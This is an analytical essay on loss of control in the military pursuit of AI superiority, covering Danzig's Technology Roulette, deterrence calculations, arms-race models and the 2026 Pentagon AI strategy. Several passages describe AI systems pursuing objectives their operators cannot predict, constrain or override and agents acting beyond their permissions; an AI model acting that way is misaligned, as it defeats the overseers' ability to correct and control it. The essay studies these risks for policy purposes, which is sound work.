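# Loss of control in the military pursuit of AI superiority: accidents, emergent effects, sabotage and proliferation

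## Danzig's warning and the meaning of loss of control

In military affairs, loss of control means that a state or armed force can no longer predict, direct or stop the effects of a technology. Those effects may come from technology the state built itself or from copies held by others. This has happened with nuclear weapons, aircraft and computer networks. Today the concern centres on artificial intelligence (AI), and it is most pressing for countries that seek technological superiority, a lead over every likely opponent in the quality of weapons and information systems.

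Richard Danzig, a lawyer who served as US Secretary of the Navy from 1998 to 2001, argued in *Technology Roulette* that pursuing such a lead makes loss of control more likely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report on 30 May 2018. Danzig wrote it for the national security community, of which he was a member. A University of Oxford seminar notice, also titled *Technology Roulette*, lists consulting for US intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense as his main work in recent years. At the report's launch on 4 June, he appeared on a CNAS panel with a retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

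Danzig had been writing about related problems for some time. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) urged the Pentagon to prepare for its predictions about future threats to be wrong. Three years later he wrote about America's dependence on insecure computer networks. At the launch of that work, according to Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security* (2014), he complained that technologists do not understand how people will use their technology and that policymakers do not understand how much it has changed the situation they face.

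Danzig's 2018 report began as a draft manuscript. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on global catastrophic risks, recommended a $260,000 grant for him to revise and publish it, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy already shared his belief that the national security community should spend more time on accidents and emergent risks, so the grant is not an independent endorsement of his argument. It later recommended another $400,352 to take the ideas to more American officials and to security leaders abroad.

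### The argument in five premises

Danzig grants that the United States has good reasons to want superiority. His objection is that superiority and security are different things. The reasoning in *Technology Roulette* comes down to five claims:

1. Technologies that are complex, opaque, novel and interactive will fail. Danzig infers this from experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, and he applies it to AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems. He expects accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, on a number of occasions.
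2. Deterrence, which works by persuading an opponent that an attack would be futile or too costly, discourages malevolence and does nothing about inadvertence.
3. Technology spreads. Proliferation almost always follows soon after innovation. The number and complexity of interactions then grow, and destructive power passes to militaries whose safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded than American ones.
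4. Nobody can reliably estimate the resulting risks, and there is no apparent way to eliminate them or even to stop them from growing. Keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a machine's action before it takes effect, offers little help, and less as time goes on.
5. The military can still dampen the increase in accidents and limit the damage, through better planning and design and through work with opponents.

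Danzig concludes that progress toward superiority will probably raise the risk of losing control.

Much of Danzig's warning depends on the claim that technology spreads. A country with a lasting monopoly would still have accidents with its own systems, but it would never encounter foreign versions of them, and it could develop them as slowly as testing required. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, Sydney Freedberg's June 2018 interview with Danzig, gives the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft as examples of monopolies that did not last. It also reports that nine states have nuclear weapons today, although many experts in the 1960s expected dozens. Danzig counts this as a success of arms control, which would mean that governments can slow the spread of a technology if they try. He doubts that AI will be as easy to hold back, because a bomb cannot copy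 itself or change its own code.

The conclusion also assumes that American progress leads other countries to build systems they otherwise would not. If China or Russia would develop a given system anyway, American restraint would spare the United States only the failures of its own version. Danzig does not ask for restraint. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he pressed the Pentagon to move much faster on AI for attacking and defending software, because whoever arrives first gains a large but perishable advantage. This is consistent with his 2018 view that superiority is a proper goal with a downside. But moving faster makes the problem harder, because rivals soon catch up and a military in a hurry has less time to find out how its new systems fail.

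People can know that a risk is growing without being able to estimate its size, because more systems in more hands means more interactions, whatever the chance that any one of them goes wrong. But an official then has to weigh a new capability, which has a price and a performance figure, against a danger that has neither. Mistakes in that judgement probably favour the capability. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* traces the American military's high hopes for new technology to causes including confirmation bias, a "can-do" culture, rivalry between the services, and programme managers who misrepresent their projects to win money. The article concerns optimism about technology in general and does not measure accident risk, but people who overrate what a system will do have little reason to look hard for ways it could go wrong.

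### Accidents, emergent effects, sabotage and proliferation

Danzig's argument covers several kinds of trouble, only some of which involve intent to harm. The examples below come from Breaking Defense, which drew on Danzig's work and other sources.

| Way of losing control | What happens | Who intends harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A system in use fails, or its users misunderstand it, and harm follows | Nobody | The Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll exceeded its estimated yield, and fallout contaminated more than 600 people |
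| Emergent effect | Systems interact and produce behaviour found in none of them alone | Nobody | In 1914 railways, telegraphs and rigid mobilisation plans together pushed governments to strike first |
| Sabotage | Someone corrupts a system, usually in secret, so that it fails or misbehaves when its owner relies on it | An opponent or a disloyal insider | Stuxnet, a computer program tailored to attack Iran's nuclear programme |
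| Proliferation | A technology reaches other states or groups by invention, copying, theft, sale or release | Possibly nobody at first; the new owner may intend harm later | The spread of stealth aircraft beyond their first builder |

The claim about deterrence applies less clearly to sabotage, because saboteurs are malevolent and the threat of retaliation might in principle deter them. CNAS's description of the report calls deterrence ineffective against accidents and emergent effects but does not mention sabotage in that sentence. In practice, saboteurs who expect to stay hidden have less to fear from retaliation. The complexity and opacity that lead to accidents also make sabotage easier to conceal, and the owner of a broken system may not be able to tell whether the cause was an accident or sabotage.

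Proliferation increases the number of places where damage can start. Danzig's report reprints a checklist for new research programmes from Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA. One of its questions is whether the agency would regret having developed a technology if somebody leaked, stole or copied it. The obvious reason for regret is that an enemy might use the technology, but Danzig adds that an enemy might also have an accident with it. He told Breaking Defense that "error is as important as malevolence." Pathogens, computer viruses, AI systems and radiation can all cross borders after a foreign accident, and the country that invented the technology may suffer along with everybody else.

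### Models, agents and autonomous weapons

Most current military AI is built around trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the examples well enough. No programmer writes the resulting rules, and nobody can simply read them off the weights. This is much of what makes AI opaque, and it helps to explain errors that no person would make. Breaking Defense, for example, mentions object-recognition software that confused a baseball bat with a toothbrush. Training the largest models takes enormous computing power, and companies do most of this training. Danzig told ChinaTalk that the government mainly runs models that others have already trained. An armed force may therefore depend on a model whose training it did not supervise.

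The AI system that an armed force puts into service includes the model, the databases it draws on and the standing instructions its operators give it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense. Two headquarters can therefore run the same model and have systems that behave differently.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions, such as which targets to strike, to people who then decide. It can influence the course of a war even though it fires no weapons. Breaking Defense describes a hypothetical program that blames Russia for a virus attack on the American power grid when North Korea was responsible. Officials still decide whether to retaliate, but the program's error leads them to retaliate against the wrong country.

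An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Stix and colleagues distinguish an agent's affordances, which are what it could do with the tools and resources around it, from its permissions, which are what its operators have authorised it to do. An agent with few of either can do little harm however badly it behaves, so both concern commanders as well as engineers.

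An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It does not have to contain a trained model. The Patriot air-defence missile, for example, had an automatic mode in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, long before the present generation of AI.

### Whose control, and over what

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, use "loss of control" more narrowly than Danzig does. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies the term to AI systems that act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. In Danzig's report, the American national security establishment is what loses control, and it can lose control of any technology it created, whether a pathogen or a program. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) connects the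 two meanings by calling the race to build artificial superintelligence, an AI more capable than national militaries, an extreme case of "technology roulette". The phrase fits that race, but most of what worried Danzig does not require a technology with objectives of its own. For example, a bomb might explode with more force than its designers calculated.

Even within AI safety, definitions of loss of control differ. Stix and colleagues compared those used by governments, laboratories and researchers, and found disagreement about how capable the AI must be and whether people could ever regain control. They propose three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They also found that in American defence documents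 the phrase can mean an adversary taking over a nuclear or autonomous weapon, the theft of information, mishaps in air combat, or interference with command and control. These uses are quite close to Danzig's list, but they leave out emergent effects.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think the confusion starts earlier, because writers on the subject seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable, and that would not come about by themselves, and then to achieve them reliably. A person can have control in this sense, and so can a company or a government. Each needs four things:

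- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety;
- parts whose goals agree with the goals of the whole.

If any of these fails, control weakens, and an AI can cause the failure without gaining control of anything. One of their examples is a court overwhelmed by evidence fabricated with AI.

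Danzig's argument fits these terms well. Security is the goal of the American defence establishment, and superiority is a lower goal meant to serve it. A misread radar contact is a failure of sensing. Sabotage can corrupt the loop at any point. Proliferation and emergent effects create more disturbances than planners can handle. If a military achieves superiority while the country grows less safe, its goals conflict. All of this can happen with the chain of command intact. In military usage, as Chin and colleagues note, control often means a commander's authority over subordinate organisations, and an officer can keep all of that authority while a weapon has effects that nobody could predict.

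The definition is so broad that a navy that loses a battle has lost some control even if all its weapons worked as designed. For military technology, a narrower definition is more useful: a state loses control when it can no longer predict, direct or stop the effects of something that it built or that others copied. This includes an AI that acts against its operators, among other cases.

Control can also decay well before anything visibly goes wrong. Safety engineers treat an accident as the late result of weaknesses that an organisation has allowed to build up. Taking this view, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends regular audits and checks on every change to a system, to find weaknesses before they lead to an accident. Investigators who fix only the immediate cause of an accident leave the other weaknesses in place.

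For Chin and colleagues, control always belongs to a particular party at a particular level. A government that steals a weapon's design may handle its copies perfectly well. But the country that invented the weapon has lost control over where the technology goes and who uses it, even though every machine involved has done what its operators wanted.

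## Technological superiority and the deterrence argument for it

American leaders accept the risks of complex new weapons mainly because they expect a technological lead to prevent war. But a lead is only one possible military aim, and officials often conflate different aims.

- Superiority, the lead that Danzig wrote about, is relative, so an opponent can end it simply by improving.
- Parity is rough equality with the strongest opponent.
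- Sufficiency is having enough to do a particular job, whatever anybody else has. A country whose missile submarines would survive a surprise attack has enough for nuclear retaliation, even if the attacker owns ten times as many warheads.
- Security is a low chance of serious harm from any cause, including the country's own weapons.

Superiority, parity and sufficiency are properties of an arsenal, whereas security is a condition of the country that owns it.

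### The three offsets

By 1947 the United States had cut its armed forces by some 85 percent. The Soviet Union kept much larger forces, and the United States had defense commitments in Europe and Asia. American planners looked for an "offset", the strategists' term for technology that makes up for smaller numbers. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the first offset was nuclear. Under the doctrine of "massive retaliation", the United States threatened to answer aggression with bombers and missiles that the Soviet Union could not yet match. The threat was fairly believable for much of the 1950s. In the 1960s the Soviet arsenal grew until each country could devastate the other, and few people then expected an American president to start a nuclear war over a conventional attack.

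The second offset, in the 1970s and 1980s, combined precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors with networks that linked them. It was meant to destroy massed Soviet tanks without using nuclear weapons. It was never needed for that, but in 1991 the US-led coalition used the same equipment against an Iraqi army built on the Soviet model. The coalition's ground campaign took 100 hours, and CNAS's *Defense Technology Strategy* (2020) puts the casualty ratio at 30 to 1. In 2003 American forces again defeated Iraq's regular army quickly, but their technology was much less useful against the insurgency that followed.

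Governments could keep these technologies to themselves for a while because they had paid for the research and controlled who saw it. The Stimson Center's *The Red Cell Project* calls this closed innovation and argues that it made an offset feasible. Those conditions have largely gone. According to CNAS, American defence research fell from 36 percent of the world's research spending in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2016.

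Chuck Hagel, then Secretary of Defense, called for a third offset in 2014, and his deputy Robert Work named AI and autonomy as its main components. This offset has always been vaguer than the first two. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), Herbert Lin, a scholar of security and technology, describes it as uncertain and also discusses China's adoption of similar approaches. The Pentagon could not settle on a top priority for several years, and CNAS found that senior officials had at various times put AI, hypersonic missiles, nuclear modernisation and microelectronics first.

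The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to "accelerate America's Military AI Dominance". He described military AI as a race and set up seven projects to demonstrate the pace "we need to stay ahead". One of them, Project Grant, is meant to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure", though Hegseth did not say what the pressure would be.

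### What officials want the lead for

Launching the strategy in Texas, Hegseth publicly justified it as defensive, saying that American dominance would keep any adversary from using AI to endanger the country's interests and citizens, according to Lokmat Times' *Must ensure America's military AI dominance so no adversary can exploit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued similarly in November 2026 that a continued lead for American AI laboratories is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

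The department's National Defense Strategy came out two weeks after the AI memorandum and has a more modest aim. Its stated goal is "not to dominate China" but to prevent anyone from dominating the United States or its allies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere. Where Does that Leave the Pacific?*. Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) quotes its instruction to "maintain a favorable balance of military power in the Indo-Pacific." The tone has changed too, since the 2018 and 2022 strategies both called China a strategic competitor and this one does not, according to *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

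Planners who want a favourable balance in one region can stop, at least in principle, once they judge that a particular invasion would fail. The pursuit of dominance in a technology has no such stopping point, because every gain by a rival calls for another gain at home. The two aims are compatible if AI dominance is only a means to a regional balance. But a Chinese planner who reads both documents would be prudent to prepare for the more ambitious aim.

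### China's aims

China announced its ambitions in AI well before the current American strategy. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligent" forms, and Chinese officers write about "intelligentised warfare", in which AI helps with sensing, command and directing unmanned weapons. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in 2022 that China should develop unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities faster. A study from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University describes a national commitment to gaining the information dominance that the United States has enjoyed in recent years.

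Much of what China has built serves the narrower purpose of keeping American forces, especially aircraft carriers, far from the Chinese mainland. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes this strategy, whose tools include accurate long-range missiles, air defences against stealth aircraft, and weapons that can blind satellites or cripple logistics. CNAS thinks such weapons would let an adversary seize what it wants by force while American forces struggle to arrive. China can succeed at this with enough military strength close to home, without being superior everywhere.

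American observers disagree about how easily Beijing can turn commercial AI into military power. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* includes the claim that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow". An opinion article in the same outlet, *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, describes a crowded market of firms with their own business models and warns against treating it as a centrally planned threat. Chinese officials are more reassuring. At a defence conference in Singapore in May 2026, Major General Meng Xiangqing endorsed Xi's call for stability "in which competition remains within reasonable bounds", according to CBS News' *Hegseth tones down warnings about China*. Such diplomatic language reveals little about what the People's Liberation Army is buying.

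### Deterrence as a calculation

A state can deter an attack by denial, making the attack likely to fail, or by punishment, threatening to retaliate afterwards. Massive retaliation was a threat of punishment. The 2026 defence strategy relies on denial along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, so that aggression "fails before it begins", in the words of Eastern Mirror's *US defence strategy puts China, Indo-Pacific first*.

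Advanced conventional weapons can serve either purpose. A threat of punishment works only if the state making it can carry it out and seems likely to do so. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* explains that some strategists argue precision weapons help with both requirements, because a government confident of success has less reason to hesitate.

The reasoning fits into a simple inequality. Suppose an attacker would gain G by winning and lose L by failing, and puts its chance of success at p. It attacks only if

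p·G > (1−p)·L

which is the same as requiring p to be greater than L/(G+L). The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Case | p | G | L | p·G | (1−p)·L | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough parity | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| The defender gains a lead (denial) | 0.3 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 28 | No |
| Rough parity, heavier punishment | 0.5 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 40 | No |
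| The defender has a lead, but the prize is larger | 0.3 | 120 | 40 | 36 | 28 | Yes |

At parity the attacker needs a chance of success above 0.4 and has 0.5, so it attacks. Better sensors and missiles on the defender's side cut the chance to 0.3, and the attack no longer pays. Heavier punishment leaves the odds alone and doubles the loss. The last row shows how a lead can fail: a government that wants something badly enough will fight for it at poor odds. (The formula counts punishment only when the attack fails. A country with nuclear weapons might retaliate even after a defeat, and a fuller version would subtract that cost whether the attacker wins or loses.)

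Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of p, so a lead that the opponent does not know about will not prevent a war, though it may win one. A government therefore has to decide which weapons to show. Showing a weapon may deter rivals, but it also lets them study and copy it. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* examines this choice with formal models and historical cases.

Beyond a certain point, a larger lead adds no deterrence. Once p has fallen to 0.3 in the example, lowering it to 0.1 changes nothing, because the attacker is already deterred. A cautious defender will want some margin, since opponents can overrate their chances, but this does not justify an unlimited lead.

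An accident has no attacker to deter. The fallout from the Castle Bravo test, for example, would have spread just as far whatever Soviet leaders thought of American resolve. Let q be the yearly chance that one of a country's own systems fails disastrously, and D the damage. If q is 0.02 and D is 500, the expected harm is 10 units a year. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.3 or doubling L does not change this, because nobody weighs a gain against a loss before a fault occurs. If the country gained its lead by rushing a complicated system into service, q may well have risen, and at 0.03 the expected harm is 15 units a year.

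Deterrence matters again after an accident has happened. A rival that mistakes a malfunction for an attack must decide how to respond, and fear of the consequences may hold it back. But because it believes that war has begun and that a second attack may be coming, striking back can seem safer than waiting.

### Whether a lead deters, and for how long

Peace is weak evidence that a technological lead deters war, because the opponent may never have meant to attack. The Soviet Union did not invade Western Europe while the United States had nuclear superiority, or later, when the two arsenals were roughly equal. In 1950, when the American nuclear lead was enormous, North Korea invaded South Korea, and China then sent troops to fight American forces. The lead may have limited what Moscow and Beijing were willing to try, but it did not stop their side from fighting over a place that mattered a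 great deal to them.

Since the Gulf War, America's rivals have mostly looked for other ways to compete. Russia has relied more heavily on nuclear weapons, much as the United States did in the 1950s, while Iran and North Korea have invested in missiles, cyber capabilities and electronic warfare. In terms of the inequality, they have looked for kinds of attack for which p is still high. American superiority thus seems to deter some attacks and divert others into different forms, such as computer viruses, which may be harder to contain than a tank battle.

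The advantage is also temporary, as it was with the atomic bomb and stealth. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief estimates that the American lead in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, has shrunk from more than a year to two to three months. Its author sees no threshold beyond which an advantage becomes decisive or permanent. A few months is too short for a better model to change what a rival's general staff expects from a war. An analyst quoted in the other Cipher Brief article argues that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest and connects them best to command systems and operational data. If he is right, staying ahead requires fielding new systems quickly, which leaves less time for testing.

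Some critics doubt that information technology can deliver lasting superiority. A CNAS commentary (2023) argues that the United States cannot "brute force its way to superiority through technology" and should prepare to fight when neither side has the better information.

### The security dilemma

A state that arms for its own protection can frighten its neighbours, who cannot be sure of its intentions and arm in turn. All may end up less safe, although none wanted a war. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is most severe when a weapon threatens an opponent's ability to defend itself or retaliate.

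AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, define strategic stability as a state of mutual deterrence in which neither rival has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. It depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive a first strike, and countries protect those weapons largely by hiding or moving them. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that a combination of new technologies could allow continuous tracking of submarines, mobile missile launchers and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and encourage an arms race.

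*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how this might happen. Drones watch the roads that missile launchers use, acoustic sensors monitor the straits that submarines pass through, and algorithms combine the data almost in real time. The other side begins to doubt that it could retaliate, so in a crisis it feels pressure to fire first. Even before a crisis, it may adopt riskier arrangements, such as planning to launch as soon as its radars report an attack or giving local commanders the authority to fire.

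The inequality above leaves out this danger because it sets the value of staying at peace at zero. In the row where the defender has a lead, attacking is worth 18 − 28, or −10, so the rival does not attack. But if the rival expects to lose its nuclear deterrent within a few years and values that future at −15, attacking now is the smaller loss, even with only a 0.3 chance of success.

The same article concludes that nuclear-armed states are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are not confident that they could retaliate. An American lead that undermined this confidence could therefore make an accident in Russia or China more likely, even if every American system worked perfectly. The article also says that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist, and that there are reasons to expect restraint, since militaries want weapons that work and leaders dislike handing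 over decisions about escalation.

History offers some support for the dilemma. In 2018 Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon, an unmanned nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, in a speech that presented Russia's new weapons as an answer to American missile defences. But analysts still disagree about whether a working Poseidon exists, and a leader can always cite a rival's actions to justify a weapon he wanted anyway. Restraint by one side has also not clearly led the other to follow. The US Air Force decided against flying its B-21 bomber without a crew on nuclear missions, while Russian sources have speculated about building uncrewed nuclear bombers.

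For AI as a whole, it is hard to tell whether a country is reacting to a rival or pursuing its own ambitions. China's 2017 plan came three years after Hagel's announcement, but it also came during a commercial boom in machine learning that would have attracted any large economy. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) found that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race, "at least at present". By 2026 Hegseth was writing of "the AI arms race" as a settled fact. He asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for 2027, up from $1 trillion, and named re-establishing deterrence as one of his three priorities, but those totals cover the whole department, so they do not show whether he is right.

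### The case for superiority and Danzig's answer

A defender of superiority can accept everything Danzig wrote about accidents and still disagree with him, because war itself causes accidents. In war, exhausted crews use weapons in numbers that no exercise reproduces, with damaged communications, against an enemy who is trying to confuse them. If a technological lead prevents a war, it also prevents the accidents that war would have caused.

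That argument can also be put as an inequality. A lead makes a country safer if

Δw·H > ΔA

where Δw is the reduction in the yearly chance of war, H is the harm a war would do, including its accidents, and ΔA is the yearly increase in expected harm from accidents in peacetime. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a war would do 1,000 units of direct harm and another 50 through accidents, and that the lead cuts its yearly chance from 2 percent to 1 percent. The lead then saves 10.5 units a year. It is worth having if it adds 5 units of accident harm and not worth having if it adds 15. A war between great powers would be so destructive that even a small reduction in its likelihood can outweigh a good many accidents.

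The calculation changes if accidents can start wars. If the new systems raise the chance of an accidental war by half a percentage point a year, they add 5.25 units of harm, half of what the lead prevents. The 5 units of ordinary accident harm cancel almost all of the remaining benefit.

Falling behind has dangers too. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, conceded in September 2026 that any new technology carries risks, but he called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A country that falls behind gives its opponents an advantage, leaves the most capable systems to others, and may cut corners to catch up. Danzig's call for speed in the ChinaTalk interview shows that he takes these dangers seriously.

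He answers that advocates of superiority count the reduction in the chance of war but not the added accidents. According to CNAS's summary, he would have the military move some of the "immense energy" it spends preparing for malevolence into preparing for inadvertence. Because he expects the technology to proliferate, he can also argue that the reduction in the chance of war lasts only as long as the lead does, while the added accidents continue for as long as anyone operates the technology, including the countries that copied it.

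Danzig's position is weakest on the size of ΔA, because he believes that nobody can estimate it reliably. If he is right, neither he nor his opponents can show whether superiority does more harm than it prevents. There is still a good case for spending more on safety while pursuing the lead, since that spending is small compared with the cost of a war or a major accident.

Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Accident and near-miss records, adjusted for hours of use, would show whether hurried systems fail more often and how much accident rates rise in wartime. Archives might show whether leaders who considered an attack gave it up because of the opponent's technology or because of its numbers, its allies or the terrain. The timing of Chinese programmes, and the internal arguments for them, would help to show whether they follow American military projects or commercial breakthroughs.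 Evidence of how a leading country uses its head start would also help. Superiority may reduce accidents, at least at home, if the country uses the time for testing, but Danzig is probably right if it uses the time to get further ahead.

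## How competition trades safety for speed

A government that believes it is in a race may decide it has no time for testing. Researchers have modelled this decision mathematically, and American policy on military AI in 2026 is a real case to compare with the models.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out one of the simplest models. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they also meant it for other technological races in which arriving first brings a large advantage. It has these variables:

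- n is the number of competing teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than willingness to take risks.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is its capability c minus its level of precaution s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first, and its own s determines what happens next: it succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain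 by changing only its own.

In one example, two teams know each other's capability, which is 0.8 for team A and 0.5 for team B, and enmity is 0.5. If A took every precaution, its score would be −0.2, and B could overtake it with any safety level below 0.7. B would race, because winning that way would be worth almost 0.7 to it, while letting A win would be worth only 0.5. A therefore has to cut its precautions until B no longer gains by overtaking.

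To win, B must choose a safety level lower than A's by more than the gap in capability, Δ, which is 0.3 here. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to B, where s is A's safety level, and losing is worth s(1 − e). B stops gaining when the two are equal:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6

A wins with a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. Both teams would have been better off if A had won with full precautions, with an expected payoff of 1 instead of 0.6 for A and 0.5 instead of 0.3 for B. But A can't take full precautions, because B could then win by taking fewer. If enmity rises to 1, A's safety level drops to 0.3. If enmity is 0.3 or less, A can take every precaution and still win.

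That example fixes the capabilities in advance. Averaging over all the capabilities that teams might have, with µ set at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
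| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

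Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions. This would be a problem for arms control, which usually relies on rivals learning more about each other. But the result assumes a single contest. In a race with many rounds, a state can watch its rival and keep to a slower pace only while the rival does too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. Repeated races are probably the better model of military AI, because states compete for decades.

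The 2013 model also assumes that teams know the odds of disaster and accept them. Officials do not know those odds for a new AI system, and if they think it is safer than it is, they will take risks they would otherwise have refused. Military AI also has no single finish line, since a state can field an unreliable targeting program, find the fault and repair it without having won or lost anything final. The model's percentages are therefore a poor guide to real weapons, but its explanation of why both sides end up with less safety than either wanted applies better.

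### When safer technology raises the total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines when inventing better safety methods fails as a remedy. In their model, two states learn gradually about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger, which gives states a reason to wait.

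In one of the draft's examples, enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If using the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, both states can hold back. They wait while one is ahead, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17 percent, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. If engineers cut the danger of each use from 21 percent to 16 percent, and the draft's other settings stay the same, the total chance that the race ends in disaster rises from roughly 4 percent to 17 percent because the states no longer wait.

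Economists call this risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that it can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety work when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Once they are, any further safety improvement reduces the total risk. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they are willing to deploy more dangerous systems, so safety research is more reliably useful between them than between mild competitors. In the model, reducing enmity never makes things worse.

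Autonomous weapons could follow this pattern. Stafford and colleagues point out that major powers have held back from fully autonomous robotic weapons partly for fear of horrific mistakes, and that a partial improvement might persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough. The thresholds of 17 and 20 percent come from invented settings, and a real defence ministry has no such number to consult. A successful demonstration could persuade it to go ahead even if the underlying risk had hardly changed.

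### The Pentagon's orders in 2026

In his January 2026 strategy for the Department of War, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its operators intend, but Hegseth did not define it or estimate either risk. He also did not distinguish between uses, although the strategy covers everything from office work to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. A three-month delay may do more harm than occasional errors in a program that drafts travel forms, but it could easily do less harm than errors in a program that proposes targets.

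The orders in the memo follow from that judgement:

- A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" puts test and evaluation, the formal trials of whether a system works and is safe to field, alongside contracting and hiring.
- The department must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a primary criterion when it buys models.
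- The department's AI office ranks projects by speed and impact. It also measures how quickly they deploy and how widely people use them. None of the measures Hegseth listed is expressly a count of errors or accidents.
- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a review of their resources.

When he launched the strategy, Hegseth said that barriers in testing and other areas were "now treated as operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

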